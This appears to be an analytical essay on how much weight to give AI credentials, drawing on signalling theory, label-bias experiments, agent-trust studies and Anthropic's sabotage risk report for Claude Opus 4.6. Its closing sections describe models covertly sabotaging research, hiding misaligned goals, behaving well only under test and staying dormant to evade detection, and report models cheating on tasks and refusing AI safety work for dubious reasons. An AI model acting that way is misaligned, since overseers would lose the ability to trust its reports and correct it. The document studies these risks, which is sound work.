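| Number of users | users notice the failures that matter and leave | price, habit or bundling with other software |

A developer's name may be little help in choosing among the leading developers' models. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on customer-service and general-assistant tasks. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions and made tools fail, and scored how consistent, robust and predictable each model was. The three developers' models had similar scores. The study included no models from new developers, so it cannot show whether well-known developers' models are more reliable than unknown developers' models. It also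 covered only two benchmarks, and the researchers warn that a system could score well on all their measures while pursuing goals that its users do not share.

Models that share a family name can differ in ways that matter for a role. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways of solving a problem and vary between them. A company that wants the same decision on the same code change every time could therefore do worse with the larger, more prestigious model in a family.

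If a system's users check its work, having many users is weak evidence that it can be trusted in a role without human review. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants spread widely despite imperfect reliability because a person approved their output. The assistants' popularity shows that people find them useful with that safeguard in place.

Leaderboards vary in what they measure. Chatbot Arena, one of the best known, shows users two anonymous answers to the same prompt and asks which was more helpful (*Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, 2025). A high rank there shows that people liked a model's answers, but not that the model would refuse a forbidden code change. Other leaderboards score agents on practical tasks, but their rankings may not carry over to new tasks. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) collects published correlations between rankings on public and hidden tasks,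 where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The correlation was 0.69 for planning tasks, in a sample of 20, and −0.13 for carrying out tasks, in a sample of 13. The second sample is so small that the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.64 and 0.45.

Rankings can also change with the length of the work. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared ten models on short tasks and on tasks that would take a person at least two hours. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B came fifth or sixth on the short tasks and third or fourth on the long ones. An allocator who relies on a ranking from short tasks could pick the wrong model for long, unsupervised work.

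Several credentials together may be weaker evidence than they seem, because one can lead to another. A high rank attracts press coverage, which attracts users, and a developer with many users can afford certificates and a safety team. For an allocator, treating the rank, the users and the certificate as independent evidence would be the same mistake as multiplying the likelihood ratios of tests that share a cause.

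### When a signal is too expensive to fake

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) studies how employers can learn from credentials that applicants choose to acquire. In its main example, less productive workers are worth 1 to an employer and more productive workers are worth 2. The employer cannot tell them apart but can see their level of education, y. Education does not raise productivity, and the money, time and effort needed to reach level y total y for less productive workers but only y / 2 for more productive ones.

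Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches some level y\* and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers will not bother if they would keep less than 1 after paying for the education, and more productive workers will acquire it if they would keep more than 1:

2 − y\* < 1, so y\* > 1

2 − y\*/2 > 1, so y\* < 2

Education therefore separates the two groups when y\* is between 1 and 2. At 1.5, for example, a less productive worker who got the education would keep only 0.5, which is less than the wage of 1 without it. A more productive worker would keep 1.25, which is more. The employer's belief that educated workers are more productive is then correct, even though the education taught them nothing useful.

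Applying this to AI systems is an inference. In place of workers there are developers of reliable and unreliable systems, and in place of the higher wage there is the gain from winning a high-trust role. A signal separates the systems if:

cost to a reliable system's developer < gain from the role < cost to an unreliable system's developer

A credential that costs more for an unreliable system's developer than for a reliable one's distinguishes the two systems only if the developer's gain from the role falls between the two costs. It can therefore stop working when the role becomes more valuable. If a credential costs 0.75 for a reliable system and 1.5 for an unreliable one, it separates them when the role is worth 1, but both developers will acquire the credential when the role is worth 3. Credentials that were adequate for choosing a chatbot may therefore cost too little to be adequate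 for choosing a system that can act without review.

Benchmark scores probably meet Spence's condition for capability, because a developer with a weak model would have to spend a great deal to reach the top of a difficult leaderboard. But Spence noted that a signal can work for one kind of ability and not for another, because having more of the second may not lower the signal's cost. A high score could cost the developer of a capable model the same amount whether or not the model would misuse its authority. The score would then help an allocator distinguish strong models from weak ones, but not decide which strong model to trust.

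Some developers can also raise a score without improving the model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a handful of companies could test many private variants on Chatbot Arena before a release and withdraw scores they did not like. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If a developer tested 27 equally good variants and published only the highest score, that score would on average be about two standard deviations of measurement error too high, by chance alone. Access to the Arena's data also helped, producing relative gains of up to 112% on a related test. How easily a developer can get a high rank therefore depends partly on its access to the leaderboard, which has no obvious connection to how its system would behave in a role.

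Safety reports fit the condition less well. Writing a reassuring one takes mostly staff time, and the developer of an unreliable system can do it about as easily as anyone else. Writing tools may narrow any remaining difference. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) analyses a general model in which people signal through the quality of something they produce. It shows that voluntary use of AI can change how hard it is to imitate good senders and can support pooling, where good and bad senders choose the same signal and the observer learns nothing from it.

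Reputation is a better reason to trust safety reports, though Spence's model deliberately leaves it out. He assumed that job applicants enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signalling, but the few leading AI developers release models several times a year. If customers would discover a false report and distrust the next one, a developer that lied would lose future business, so developers with more future business have a stronger reason to be honest. This argument is strongest for claims that outsiders can check and for failures that become public. It is weak for small developers with little future business to lose, and for rare failures that may come to light only after several newer models have replaced the one in the report.

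The contents of a report can also matter more than its existence. For example, a buyer who knew only that Anthropic had published a long system card for Opus 4.6 would have missed that Apollo Research could draw no conclusion about the model's alignment from its tests.

If a certificate's only cost is a fee, it cannot separate reliable systems from unreliable ones, because the fee is the same for both. Such a certificate can still become a standard requirement. Suppose half of all systems are reliable, and buyers value a reliable system at 2 and an unreliable one at 1. They pay 1.5, the average, for any certified system and assume that any uncertified system is unreliable. At a fee of 0.3, every developer buys a certificate, because 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.2 is more than the 1 they would get without it. Buyers then never see an uncertified system that could prove their assumption wrong. Spence showed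 that a job requirement can persist in this way even though it conveys no information.

A certificate is more informative if unreliable systems cost more to certify. Suppose the fee is still 0.3, but assessors find faults in unreliable systems that would cost a further 1.2 to hide or work around. Certification then costs 1.5 for an unreliable system and 0.3 for a reliable one, so if the role is worth 1, only reliable systems are worth certifying. The developer does not need to know in advance which kind of system it has, as long as it learns the cost before deciding whether to continue. Proposals for independent certification aim in part to create this difference in cost.

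Even then, a single pass mark may be set at the wrong level. In Spence's example, education comes only in amounts of one or three units. One unit is too easy to get to separate the groups, and three units are not worth it even for the more productive workers. A certificate with only one level could likewise be too easy for a role merging code and too demanding for one sorting email.

Buyers could also ask more of some developers than of others. In Spence's model, two groups of equally able people can face different thresholds, say 1.1 and 1.9, and the employer's beliefs prove correct for each group. By analogy, a new developer might need several audits to earn the trust that an established one gets for a single report. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, doubted that such a gap would last, because able workers facing the higher threshold could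 offer to work for less in return for an easier requirement, which would benefit both sides. A new AI developer could similarly offer a discount or a free trial. But if a single bad approval could cost far more than the system's price, a discount may do little to persuade buyers.

### How much weight to give the group

Spence distinguished signals, which applicants can change, from indices, which they cannot. A new developer can buy a certificate this month, but it cannot buy a ten-year record. The economist Edmund Phelps (1972), in *The statistical theory of racism and sexism*, proposed a model of how an employer might combine a fixed characteristic of this kind with an individual's test score. In Aigner and Cain's version, the score y equals the person's true skill q plus a random error u. The employer's best estimate of the skill is:

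estimate = g × own score + (1 − g) × group average

The weight g is the reliability of the score, in the statistical sense of how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences:

g = variance of q / (variance of q + variance of u)

Suppose true quality varies within a group with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the test's errors have a standard deviation of 30 points, the weight g is 100 / (100 + 900) = 0.1. If the errors have a standard deviation of about 3.3 points, g is 0.9. Even with the same test errors, g falls when the group's members are nearly equal in quality, because more of the difference between their scores is due to chance.

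Return to the company choosing between systems A and B to approve code changes, and let it rate quality in the role out of 100 instead of dividing systems into reliable and unreliable. Systems from A's developer average 80, and systems from new developers like B's average 60. A scores 75 on the company's test and B scores 90. With an unreliable test, where g = 0.1:

A: 0.1 × 75 + 0.9 × 80 = 79.5

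B: 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 60 = 63

With a reliable test, where g = 0.9:

A: 0.9 × 75 + 0.1 × 80 = 75.5

B: 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 60 = 87

The systems and their scores are the same in both cases, but the company prefers A after the poor test and B after the good one. B moves ahead once g exceeds 4/7, or about 0.57. The company's choice depends more on the credential when the test is worse. With g at 0.1, B would need a score of 255 to match A, and even a perfect 100 would raise its estimate only to 64.

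An allocator can try to measure g. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimates a ratio of the same form for leaderboards of AI agents. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and turns its output into actions. Across nine benchmarks, the ratio was between 0.935 and 0.994 for ranking complete agents and between 0.148 and 0.841 for ranking the underlying models. A leaderboard rank is therefore weaker evidence for a company that plans to run the model in its own scaffold than for one buying the complete agent.

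Adding more tasks to the tests would not fix this. On Online-Mind2Web, a web browsing benchmark, Hardy and colleagues calculated that even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the ratio for models only from 0.148 to 0.153, because the models' ranking depended so heavily on the scaffold. Testing each model with more scaffolds would help more.

Even a ratio of 0.99 shows only that a ranking would hold up on similar tasks. In Phelps's model, g is the square of the correlation between the score and the quality that the allocator cares about. Suppose a leaderboard has a ratio of 0.95, but what it measures correlates only 0.5 with quality in the role. If the remaining measurement error is unrelated to the role, g is 0.95 × 0.5², or about 0.24. The estimates are then 78.8 for A and 67.2 for B, so even with a very precise leaderboard, the company would be choosing mainly by the developer's name.

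The test may also be less reliable for some candidates than for others. *A characterization of "Phelpsian" statistical discrimination* (2018) mentions that a test may have been designed with one group in mind. An AI benchmark might similarly use a scaffold that suits established developers' models. Suppose both groups average 70, but g is 0.8 for established developers and 0.4 for new ones. A system that scores 90 would get an estimate of 86 if its developer is established and 78 if its developer is new. For a score of 50, the estimates would be 54 and 62, so the less reliable test helps weak newcomers and hurts strong ones. If allocators consider only high scorers for a high-trust role, the newcomers they see would mostly be ones the test hurts.

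Aigner and Cain add that employers may dislike uncertainty itself. The variance that remains after the test is (1 − g) × the variance of q, which in this example is 20 for the established developer's system and 60 for the newcomer's. An employer who subtracts a tenth of this variance as a risk penalty would deduct 2 points from the established developer's system and 6 from the newcomer's, even if both had the same expected quality. Aigner and Cain thought such penalties too small to explain pay gaps between groups of workers, partly because large firms can tolerate an occasional bad hire. A company that fears a single approval could be catastrophic might reasonably apply a much larger penalty.

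### Whether relying on the prior is justified

If the group averages are right, ignoring them makes the company's estimates worse. Taking each score at face value makes the average squared error 1 / g times as large as it is with Phelps's formula. With g at 0.1, the typical error would be 30 points instead of about 9.5. The company would also choose B for its higher score, although under the model's assumptions A has an 89% chance of being better. Aigner and Cain argue that an employer who uses accurate averages in this way is not discriminating in the economic sense, because each group's average pay matches its average productivity.

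That defence concerns averages and does not help an individual system that is better than its group. Suppose one system from each group has a true quality of 85. With g at 0.1, the established developer's system would receive an estimate of 80.5 on average, and the new developer's system 62.5. The new developer cannot close the gap by building a better system, because the test barely registers the improvement. This also harms the allocator, which will sometimes reject the best system available.

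Onuchic (2022), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, reports that some readers think Phelps's theory justifies discrimination as unfortunate but efficient. She replies, in part, that the quality of the test need not be fixed. In some newer models, employers choose how precisely to learn about each worker, and their choice can create or prevent unequal treatment. Phelps's theory also takes workers' skills as given, whereas in models such as Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury's, employers' beliefs can discourage people from acquiring skills.

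It also matters whether the averages are accurate. The formula works just as smoothly with a wrong average, and the resulting error is:

error in the estimate = (1 − g) × (believed average − true average)

Suppose the company's averages of 80 and 60 are out of date, and both groups now average 75. With g at 0.1, the correct estimates are 75 for A and 76.5 for B, so the company should narrowly prefer B. Instead, it applies Phelps's formula correctly to the old averages, estimates that A is ahead by 16.5 points, and wrongly chooses A.

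*Misperception and informativeness in statistical discrimination* (Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when employers who are mistaken about group averages get better information about individuals. The information reduces the influence of the mistake, which raises pay for groups that employers underrated and lowers it for groups they overrated. In the example, a test with g at 0.9 would cut the error in B's estimate from 13.5 points to 1.5. Developers therefore have a reason to prefer uninformative tests if their reputation is inflated and better tests if they are underrated. The paper also shows that better information does not always narrow the gap between groups, since employers can use it to assign workers to different tasks.

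Aigner and Cain doubted that employers would stay mistaken for long, because a firm that overpaid one group would lose money to competitors with better judgment. They allowed an exception for errors that every employer shared. Allocators of AI systems may share errors in this way, because many of them read the same leaderboards and news about developers. They may also see too few serious failures to learn that an average is wrong.

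Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2025) found in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* that fewer than 7% of empirical economics papers on discrimination considered mistaken beliefs. An earlier version of the study (2019) reports that discrimination based on mistaken beliefs decreased when evaluators received accurate information. The same correction may not work on people choosing AI systems, but an allocator could try it with little effort by writing down the average it is using, where the figure came from and which models it covers.

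Rabanser and colleagues found that two years of rapid gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability, so a developer's reputation for increasingly capable models is a poor substitute for a record of reliable ones. Their results also suggest that some parts of a record go out of date faster than others, because recent models were noticeably better at judging their own chances of success but not much more consistent from one attempt to the next.

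An allocator also has to decide which group a system belongs to. Onuchic observes that economic theories of discrimination offer almost no explanation of why some characteristics define groups and others do not. System B comes from a new developer, but it might be built on a well-known model whose other versions average 78 in similar roles. Using that average with g at 0.1 would raise B's estimate from 63 to 79.2, almost level with A's 79.5. Neither grouping is obviously wrong, and the company's test is too weak to settle the matter. A test with g at 0.6 would put B ahead on either grouping, so the company might do better to spend money improving the test than refining its view of the developers.

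## How people and AI judges respond to credentials

Phelps's formula gives the weight an allocator should put on a group average. To learn how much weight people and AI judges actually put on a credential, researchers show them the same work under different labels. Any systematic difference in the ratings must come from the label. It is harder to say whether the difference is a mistake, because outside the experiment the label may carry real information.

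### People

An author's name can influence expert reviewers even when they have the whole work in front of them. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, describes a 2022 experiment in which Jürgen Huber and colleagues showed referees the same paper under different names. The referees found it more novel, relevant and clearly written when the named author was a Nobel laureate. People might similarly think better of an AI system because its developer is famous. But the referees were judging a finished text, while someone deciding how much to trust an AI system is predicting its future behaviour and has more reason to consider who made it.

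In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) studied labels that attribute writing to a person or an AI. They asked 505 adults in the United States to each rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories, using a scale from 1 to 5. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as an appeal to tradition. The researchers told one group that a person had written the comments and another that an AI had. They told two more groups that a person and an AI had worked together, with the person leading in one case and the AI in the other. They told a fifth group nothing about the source.

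Participants who saw no label gave the fallacious comments an average rating of 2.40. The average was 3.35 when the label said a person had written them, 3.37 when it named a person with AI assistance, and 2.53 when it named an AI. Sound comments received similar ratings under every label. The AI label therefore made people no harsher than having no label, and the effect looks like leniency towards human authors. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, and the labels named a kind of author. A programmer choosing a coding agent might react differently to a certificate or a developer's name.

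Participants also reported more trust in commenters they believed to be human, but the trust people report does not always match how they act. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) review research on this mismatch in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*. Some people say they trust an AI system and then do not use it. In one cross-cultural study, participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet changed their judgements about as much after advice from either. A company that surveyed its staff about their trust in a newly certified system could therefore misjudge how carefully they would check its work.

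People may also distrust an AI system despite evidence that it performs well. Everett and colleagues give the example of autonomous weapons, which could be more efficient than soldiers. People still strongly distrust these weapons, largely because they see them as less moral, and a certificate of accuracy would not address that objection.

### AI models as graders

AI graders can also respond to names. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni et al., 2025), ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini judged blog posts under true and false authorship labels. Claude's name raised a post's scores whichever model had written it, and Gemini's name lowered them, even when Gemini was the judge. False labels shifted quality ratings by up to 12 percentage points and preferences by up to 50, enough to reverse some rankings.

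In October 2026, Popov tested the newer models GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model scored the writing in four of Popov's own documents from 0 to 10. For each document, only the filename changed. It suggested that the document came from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Sergey, Chen or nobody in particular. Each model scored every combination of document and filename 152 times.

Labelling a text with an AI model's name, rather than a neutral filename or the name Sergey, lowered the average score by 0.09 points with the GPT judge and 0.20 with Gemini, and raised it by 0.12 with Claude. The judges did not consistently favour their own developers' models. These shifts are much smaller than the largest that Saraf and colleagues found. Newer judges may be harder to sway, but the studies also used different texts and presented the labels differently.

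The effects on individual documents were larger than the small averages suggest. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored a book extract 0.56 points lower under Claude's name than under its rivals' names, and an answer to an exam question 0.75 points higher. Changing the label on a document shifted its score by up to 0.85 points, while the average scores for the best and worst documents differed by only 1.9 points. A company that used this judge to compare two systems on a handful of documents could therefore pick the wrong one if the judge saw their names, even if names made little difference on average.

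This bias would be difficult to measure once and subtract. In a small follow-up, Claude's name raised Sonnet's score for the exam answer by 0.69 points when the text was sent through an outside service. When Popov ran the same model through Claude's own tools, the name barely changed the score for pasted text and lowered the score for an uploaded file by 0.28. Popov then repeated the main experiment with 90 AI-written texts. All three judges gave lower scores under AI names than under human names, by 0.11 to 0.13 points on average. But for Sonnet, only about 18% of the variation due to labels was consistent across texts, compared with about 63% for each of the other two judges.

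Product names carry reputations, so a judge that favours its own name might be responding to the brand. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, left product names out to avoid this. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200, then scored selections on a seven-point scale. The researchers told the judge that each selection was either its own or another language model's, sometimes falsely. Selections scored 0.43 points higher on average when labelled as the judge's own, regardless of which model had made them, and all ten judges showed a difference in this direction.

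The effect was weaker when the judges scored research proposals. Labeling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by about 0.2 points out of 10 but lowered its feasibility score by about 0.1. Neither task has a correct answer, so the results may not carry over to grading code that either works or fails. They still give developers reason for caution about telling a model that it is grading its own work.

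Labels do not always affect AI judges. Nahar and colleagues gave their comments to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found no significant difference between any two labels after correcting for multiple comparisons. An experiment of that size could still miss shifts as small as those Popov reported.

### Claimed expertise and rank

An AI agent working with others often has to decide whether to accept an answer it cannot fully check. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) tested how an endorser's title affects this decision. They added a line to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine, saying that someone with a given title favoured a particular answer. In medicine, the titles ranged from first-year medical student to board-certified physician.

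Across 11 open models, endorsements from people with higher titles generally had more influence, whether the endorsements were right or wrong. Without endorsements, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54% of one set of medical questions correctly. A physician's endorsement raised its accuracy by 38 percentage points when correct and lowered it by 36 when wrong. A first-year student's wrong endorsement lowered it by only 2.

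Deferring to a physician is sensible if physicians are usually right, and the models could not know that the physicians in this experiment were set up to be wrong as often as right. DeepSeek-R1 became more confident when a physician led it to a wrong answer, which is more worrying. The researchers read each model's probabilities for the options without letting it write out its reasoning, so a model that worked through the question first might be better at resisting wrong advice.

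Mammen and colleagues also compared models' internal activity on answers written in expert and novice styles, with no titles attached. Subtracting the difference made models less susceptible to misleading endorsements from experts. This suggests expert titles and expert-sounding prose influence a model in related ways, so an agent might gain undeserved authority by writing like a specialist.

Job titles had a smaller effect in Qu, Fu and Hu's *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026). Four small, older open models answered a question, saw the answers of six simulated colleagues, and answered again. When the colleagues disagreed with one another, the models abandoned a correct answer 15.6% of the time. Giving one colleague a title such as "team leader" raised this to 20.6%. The title also slightly reduced how often the models corrected their own mistakes, from 32.7% to 30.4%. Agreement among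 the colleagues influenced the models far more than a title did.

They found a larger effect when they raised the number of colleagues with titles from one to five, which made the models 28 to 30 percentage points more likely to switch to those colleagues' answer. But all the colleagues with titles gave the same answer and everyone else gave a different one, so each new title also added a vote for that answer. The experiment therefore cannot separate the influence of titles from that of numbers.

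Labels that do not imply rank may matter less. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) tested three models by sending them a wrong answer to a question they had already answered correctly. The researchers described the message as coming from a teammate, a tool or no particular source. On the larger of two question sets, the label made no significant difference. For two of the models, most comparisons were precise enough to rule out a gap of more than 5 percentage points, but the third changed its answers too rarely to tell. Under the "teammate" label, 49 of the 51 changed answers matched the wrong answer in the message, which suggests that errors could spread between agents even without a credential.

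Citations seem to work differently from titles. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) tested seven models on true and false claims with real citations, fabricated ones or none. Both kinds of citation made the models hallucinate more, and adding a fabricated citation to a true claim raised the hallucination rate by 3 to 22 percentage points. The prestige of the cited publication hardly mattered. An AI reviewer with the same weakness might be swayed by a safety report full of references, whether the sources were good or poor, although the experiment did not test this.

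*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a pipeline in which one agent always gave the same biased recommendation. When later agents received a cue to treat that agent as an authority, the pipeline was wrong every time; without the cue, it made no errors. The later agents may simply have been following their instructions. Even so, the example shows how an allocator's mistake about one system could spread to others if the allocator tells them to defer to it.

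### Whether credentials count for more when evidence is poor

According to Phelps's formula, a credential should have more influence when the direct evidence is less reliable. A proper test would give people or models the same systems and credentials with either precise or noisy test results, tell them how noisy the results were, and compare how much the credentials influenced their judgments. None of these experiments did this, although two were similar enough to provide weak evidence.

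In the experiment by Qu et al., a title made models abandon a correct answer 5 percentage points more often when colleagues disagreed with one another, but only 2.1 points more often when all six gave the same wrong answer. The odds of abandoning it rose by about 40% and 10%, respectively. The title therefore had a larger effect when the other evidence was mixed, as Phelps's formula would suggest. A simpler explanation is that when everyone agrees, a title cannot help a model choose between competing answers.

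The results from Nahar and colleagues fit the formula less well. If the weight on the individual's score stays fixed, a higher group average raises every estimate by the same amount. Believing that a person wrote the comments should therefore have raised the ratings of both sound and fallacious comments, but it raised only the ratings of fallacious ones.

The formula could still fit if the label also made people read less carefully. Their own impression of each comment would then be less reliable, so they would rate it closer to the group average. This could cancel the label's benefit for sound comments, while fallacious comments would gain from both the label and the shift toward the average. Participants did spend less time on the task, about 25 minutes rather than 28, when the label said that a person had written the comments, alone or with AI assistance. But the researchers did not vary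 how carefully people read, so this explanation remains a guess.

### How agents respond to a track record

The models in these experiments could not find out whether a credential was deserved. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) let agents learn about a teammate over a series of games. Chen measured trust by how much an agent reduced its checking when checks cost money and mistakes could be fatal.

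Four agents must give a four-part password to escape a room. Each can solve one part. For the other parts, it sees which agents have endorsed an answer but not the answer itself. It can pay a coin to see another puzzle and solve it independently. An agent that volunteers a wrong password dies, and if nobody volunteers in a round, the game eliminates an agent at random. Survivors keep their remaining coins if the team escapes. Three agents run on the model being tested, and the fourth follows a script, so Chen controls when it makes mistakes. The others can only infer a mistake from conflicting endorsements or a failed password.

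Some models check more than others by temperament. Chen therefore compares each model with a copy of itself that remembers nothing from earlier games. If a model with a memory checks a reliable team less than its forgetful copy does, Chen counts the difference as trust. The table gives the average number of checks per game, leaving out games in which the scripted teammate was wrong:

| Model | No memory | Teammate always right | Teammate wrong in first game only |
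|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

With a reliable teammate, the first four models cut their checking by roughly 60% to 85%. Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed. GPT-5.4-mini's cut was smaller, and it was statistically significant according to Chen's main text but not according to the appendix.

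Models' checking did not closely track their teammates' reliability. After the same record of one failure followed by ten correct games, Gemini 3.1 Pro checked its teammate about as much as if it had no memory, while Sonnet checked no more than if the teammate had never failed. Sonnet's total checking was also almost the same after two or three early failures. Much of Sonnet's drop in checking may therefore have come from learning to play the game with its team. Chen argues against this explanation in general, because most models' checking depended on the teammate's record and agents cited that record in their reasoning.

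Failures after a good start reduced trust. When the teammate got three games right and the next two wrong, Opus's checks rose to 2.51 per game and Sonnet's to 2.87. Models also differed in how much they focused their checks on a teammate that had failed. After a single early failure, GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at that teammate, compared with 7% for its forgetful copy. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share was 28%, compared with 3%. Opus and Sonnet aimed about a quarter of their checks at that teammate, almost the same share as their forgetful copies and about what they would do if they spread their checks evenly over the four puzzles.

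Trust returned more slowly than it first formed, and the timing of failures mattered as well as their number. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at a teammate that had failed in the first two games, but only 24% at one that had failed in the first and fifth, even though the latter's second failure was more recent. A good start had mixed effects. By the last three games, Opus was less suspicious of a teammate that had failed in the fourth and fifth games than of one that had failed in the first two. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more suspicious of the teammate that had failed later.

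GPT-5.1 earned the most coins under every pattern of failures, and Gemini 2.5 Flash earned the fewest. In the games with failures, 99% of Flash's deaths happened because nobody volunteered. Chen concludes that requiring agents to check as much as possible is not a safety policy. The warning is fair for work in which delay does harm, but the result depends on the game's harsh penalty for indecision. A company that lets an agent merge code can usually wait for another check.

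The experiment is also small, with five runs per model for the reliable teammate and ten for each pattern of failures. The puzzles are simple arithmetic, and the teammate never failed more than three times in eleven games. The results therefore show that most of the models respond to a teammate's record, but not whether they would check the right amount if the teammate were wrong half the time.

*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) comes closer to answering that question. Chu and Huang wrote 324 scenarios in which a model makes three decisions about relying on, checking or helping an imperfect partner. Because the scenarios specify all the probabilities and costs, the researchers could calculate the best choice at each step. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three steps in 97% of the scenarios. The other six models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, did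 so in 57% to 82%.

Some models responded to the evidence too strongly. In pairs of scenarios that differed only in the partner's history or the rules behind it, Sonnet 5 changed its decision exactly when it should have. But in 14% of the pairs, at least one of its decisions was wrong. For example, it bought an expensive guarantee after a partner's failure when a cheaper contract that rewarded good performance would have been better.

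Models also bought tests they did not need. In 32 scenarios where the best choice was not to test the partner, Sonnet 5 bought a test 29 times and Gemini 3.8 Flash 26 times. Of the 108 unnecessary tests the models bought in total, 61 would have been worthless even if they had been free, because no result could have improved a later decision. Buying those 61 was the same error as giving systems A and B the easy test when no result could change the company's choice. In 24 of the scenarios, Chu and Huang also told the models exactly how likely each possible state of the partner was. This corrected some mistakes and introduced others, so misjudging their partners' reliability was not the models' only problem.

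## Trust carried over from earlier models

When a developer decides how far to trust a new model, that model has no track record, but the models it replaces do. Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 contains an unusually explicit argument for carrying trust over from earlier models.

Sabotage here means that an AI system with powerful access inside an organisation uses that access, on its own initiative, to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of a later catastrophe. For example, a model might gradually misrepresent research results until its developer relied on a safeguard that the model could later exploit. Anthropic rated this risk "very low but not negligible" for Opus 4.6, which already had considerable access because Anthropic was using it heavily to write code and generate data.

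### The continuity argument

Anthropic's main concern is what it calls dangerous coherent misaligned goals. A model with such goals would pursue them across a wide range of ordinary work, adapt its behaviour to the situation and try to keep the goals hidden. One of Anthropic's reasons for thinking that Opus 4.6 has no such goals runs as follows:

- People used earlier Claude models very widely, sometimes with a lot at stake. These models include Opus 4.5, the immediate predecessor.
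- If any of those models had been coherently pursuing misaligned goals, Anthropic would probably have seen warning signs.
- It saw none.
- Its training therefore tends to produce models without such goals, at least when a new model broadly resembles the old ones.
- Opus 4.6 is similar enough to Opus 4.5 in its training and capabilities.

Anthropic concludes that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to have dangerous coherent goals. Its argument supplies a Bayesian prior, which tests of Opus 4.6 itself can raise or lower.

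Anthropic acknowledges that its argument does not cover every future model, because the argument depends on having observed a similar and not dramatically weaker model in use, and on having looked hard for problems without finding any. Anthropic also accepts that somebody could poison the training data, which might change a model's alignment even if its capabilities and the training methods stayed the same.

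### What the earlier models had a chance to show

The claim about wide use is the easiest to accept. Anthropic had let Opus 4.5 work as a coding agent on its research infrastructure, and outside use was far greater. But Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, so its public record covered less than three months when Anthropic made the argument. Older models had longer records but resembled Opus 4.6 less. Anthropic also says it knows less about other organisations' use of its models than about its own.

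The record of earlier models covers only the jobs they did. Anthropic considers sabotage very unlikely where models cannot reliably do complex technical work and people closely review what they do. It considers sabotage highly plausible where models routinely do significant technical work with very little oversight, as senior staff do. Anyone who moved a new model from the first kind of role to the second would be relying on a record from much easier conditions.

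### Whether misalignment would have left signs

Anthropic's researchers and many outside researchers spent substantial time looking for dangerous goals in Opus 4.5 and similar models. They found no viable attempt at the kinds of sabotage Anthropic worries about. Earlier models also behaved much the same in testing, internal use and external use. If Anthropic's training tended to produce models that behaved well only during tests, their behavior should have changed once they were confident they were in real use.

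In one partial exception, the UK's AI Security Institute discovered before release that Opus 4.5 sometimes refused to help with AI safety research for dubious reasons. Anthropic had not noticed these refusals, which were rare in ordinary use. They are mild evidence that a developer's own tests can miss unwanted behavior in a model.

What counts as a warning sign is also less clear than it sounds. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the report twice. In the March 2026 update of its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR objects that Anthropic never gives even a rough idea of how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would be incompatible with its conclusion. Without such a limit, almost any incident short of obvious sabotage can be explained as something else.

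While measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR found 5 runs in which Opus 4.5 cheated and 19 in which Opus 4.6 did. The software and the methods for detecting cheating differed between the models, so the comparison is rough. Anthropic attributes most of the misbehaviour it saw in Opus 4.6 to excessive eagerness to finish assigned tasks. METR agrees that such failures are not strong indicators of coherent misaligned goals, but it treats them as weak evidence that some misaligned goals are present.

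Anthropic concedes that a misaligned model might do nothing suspicious for many months after its release to avoid being caught. Its clean record would then be no evidence of alignment, because an aligned model would have the same record.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this concession matters. Suppose an allocator thinks that 5% of models from a certain kind of training have dangerous goals. A model that acts on such goals leaves signs 95% of the time, and a model without them never does. A clean record then lowers the probability of dangerous goals from 5% to about 0.3%. But if 30% of the misaligned models would take no risks, a clean record lowers it only to 1.7%. Watching the model for longer could not bring it below 1.5%, since those models would go on behaving well.

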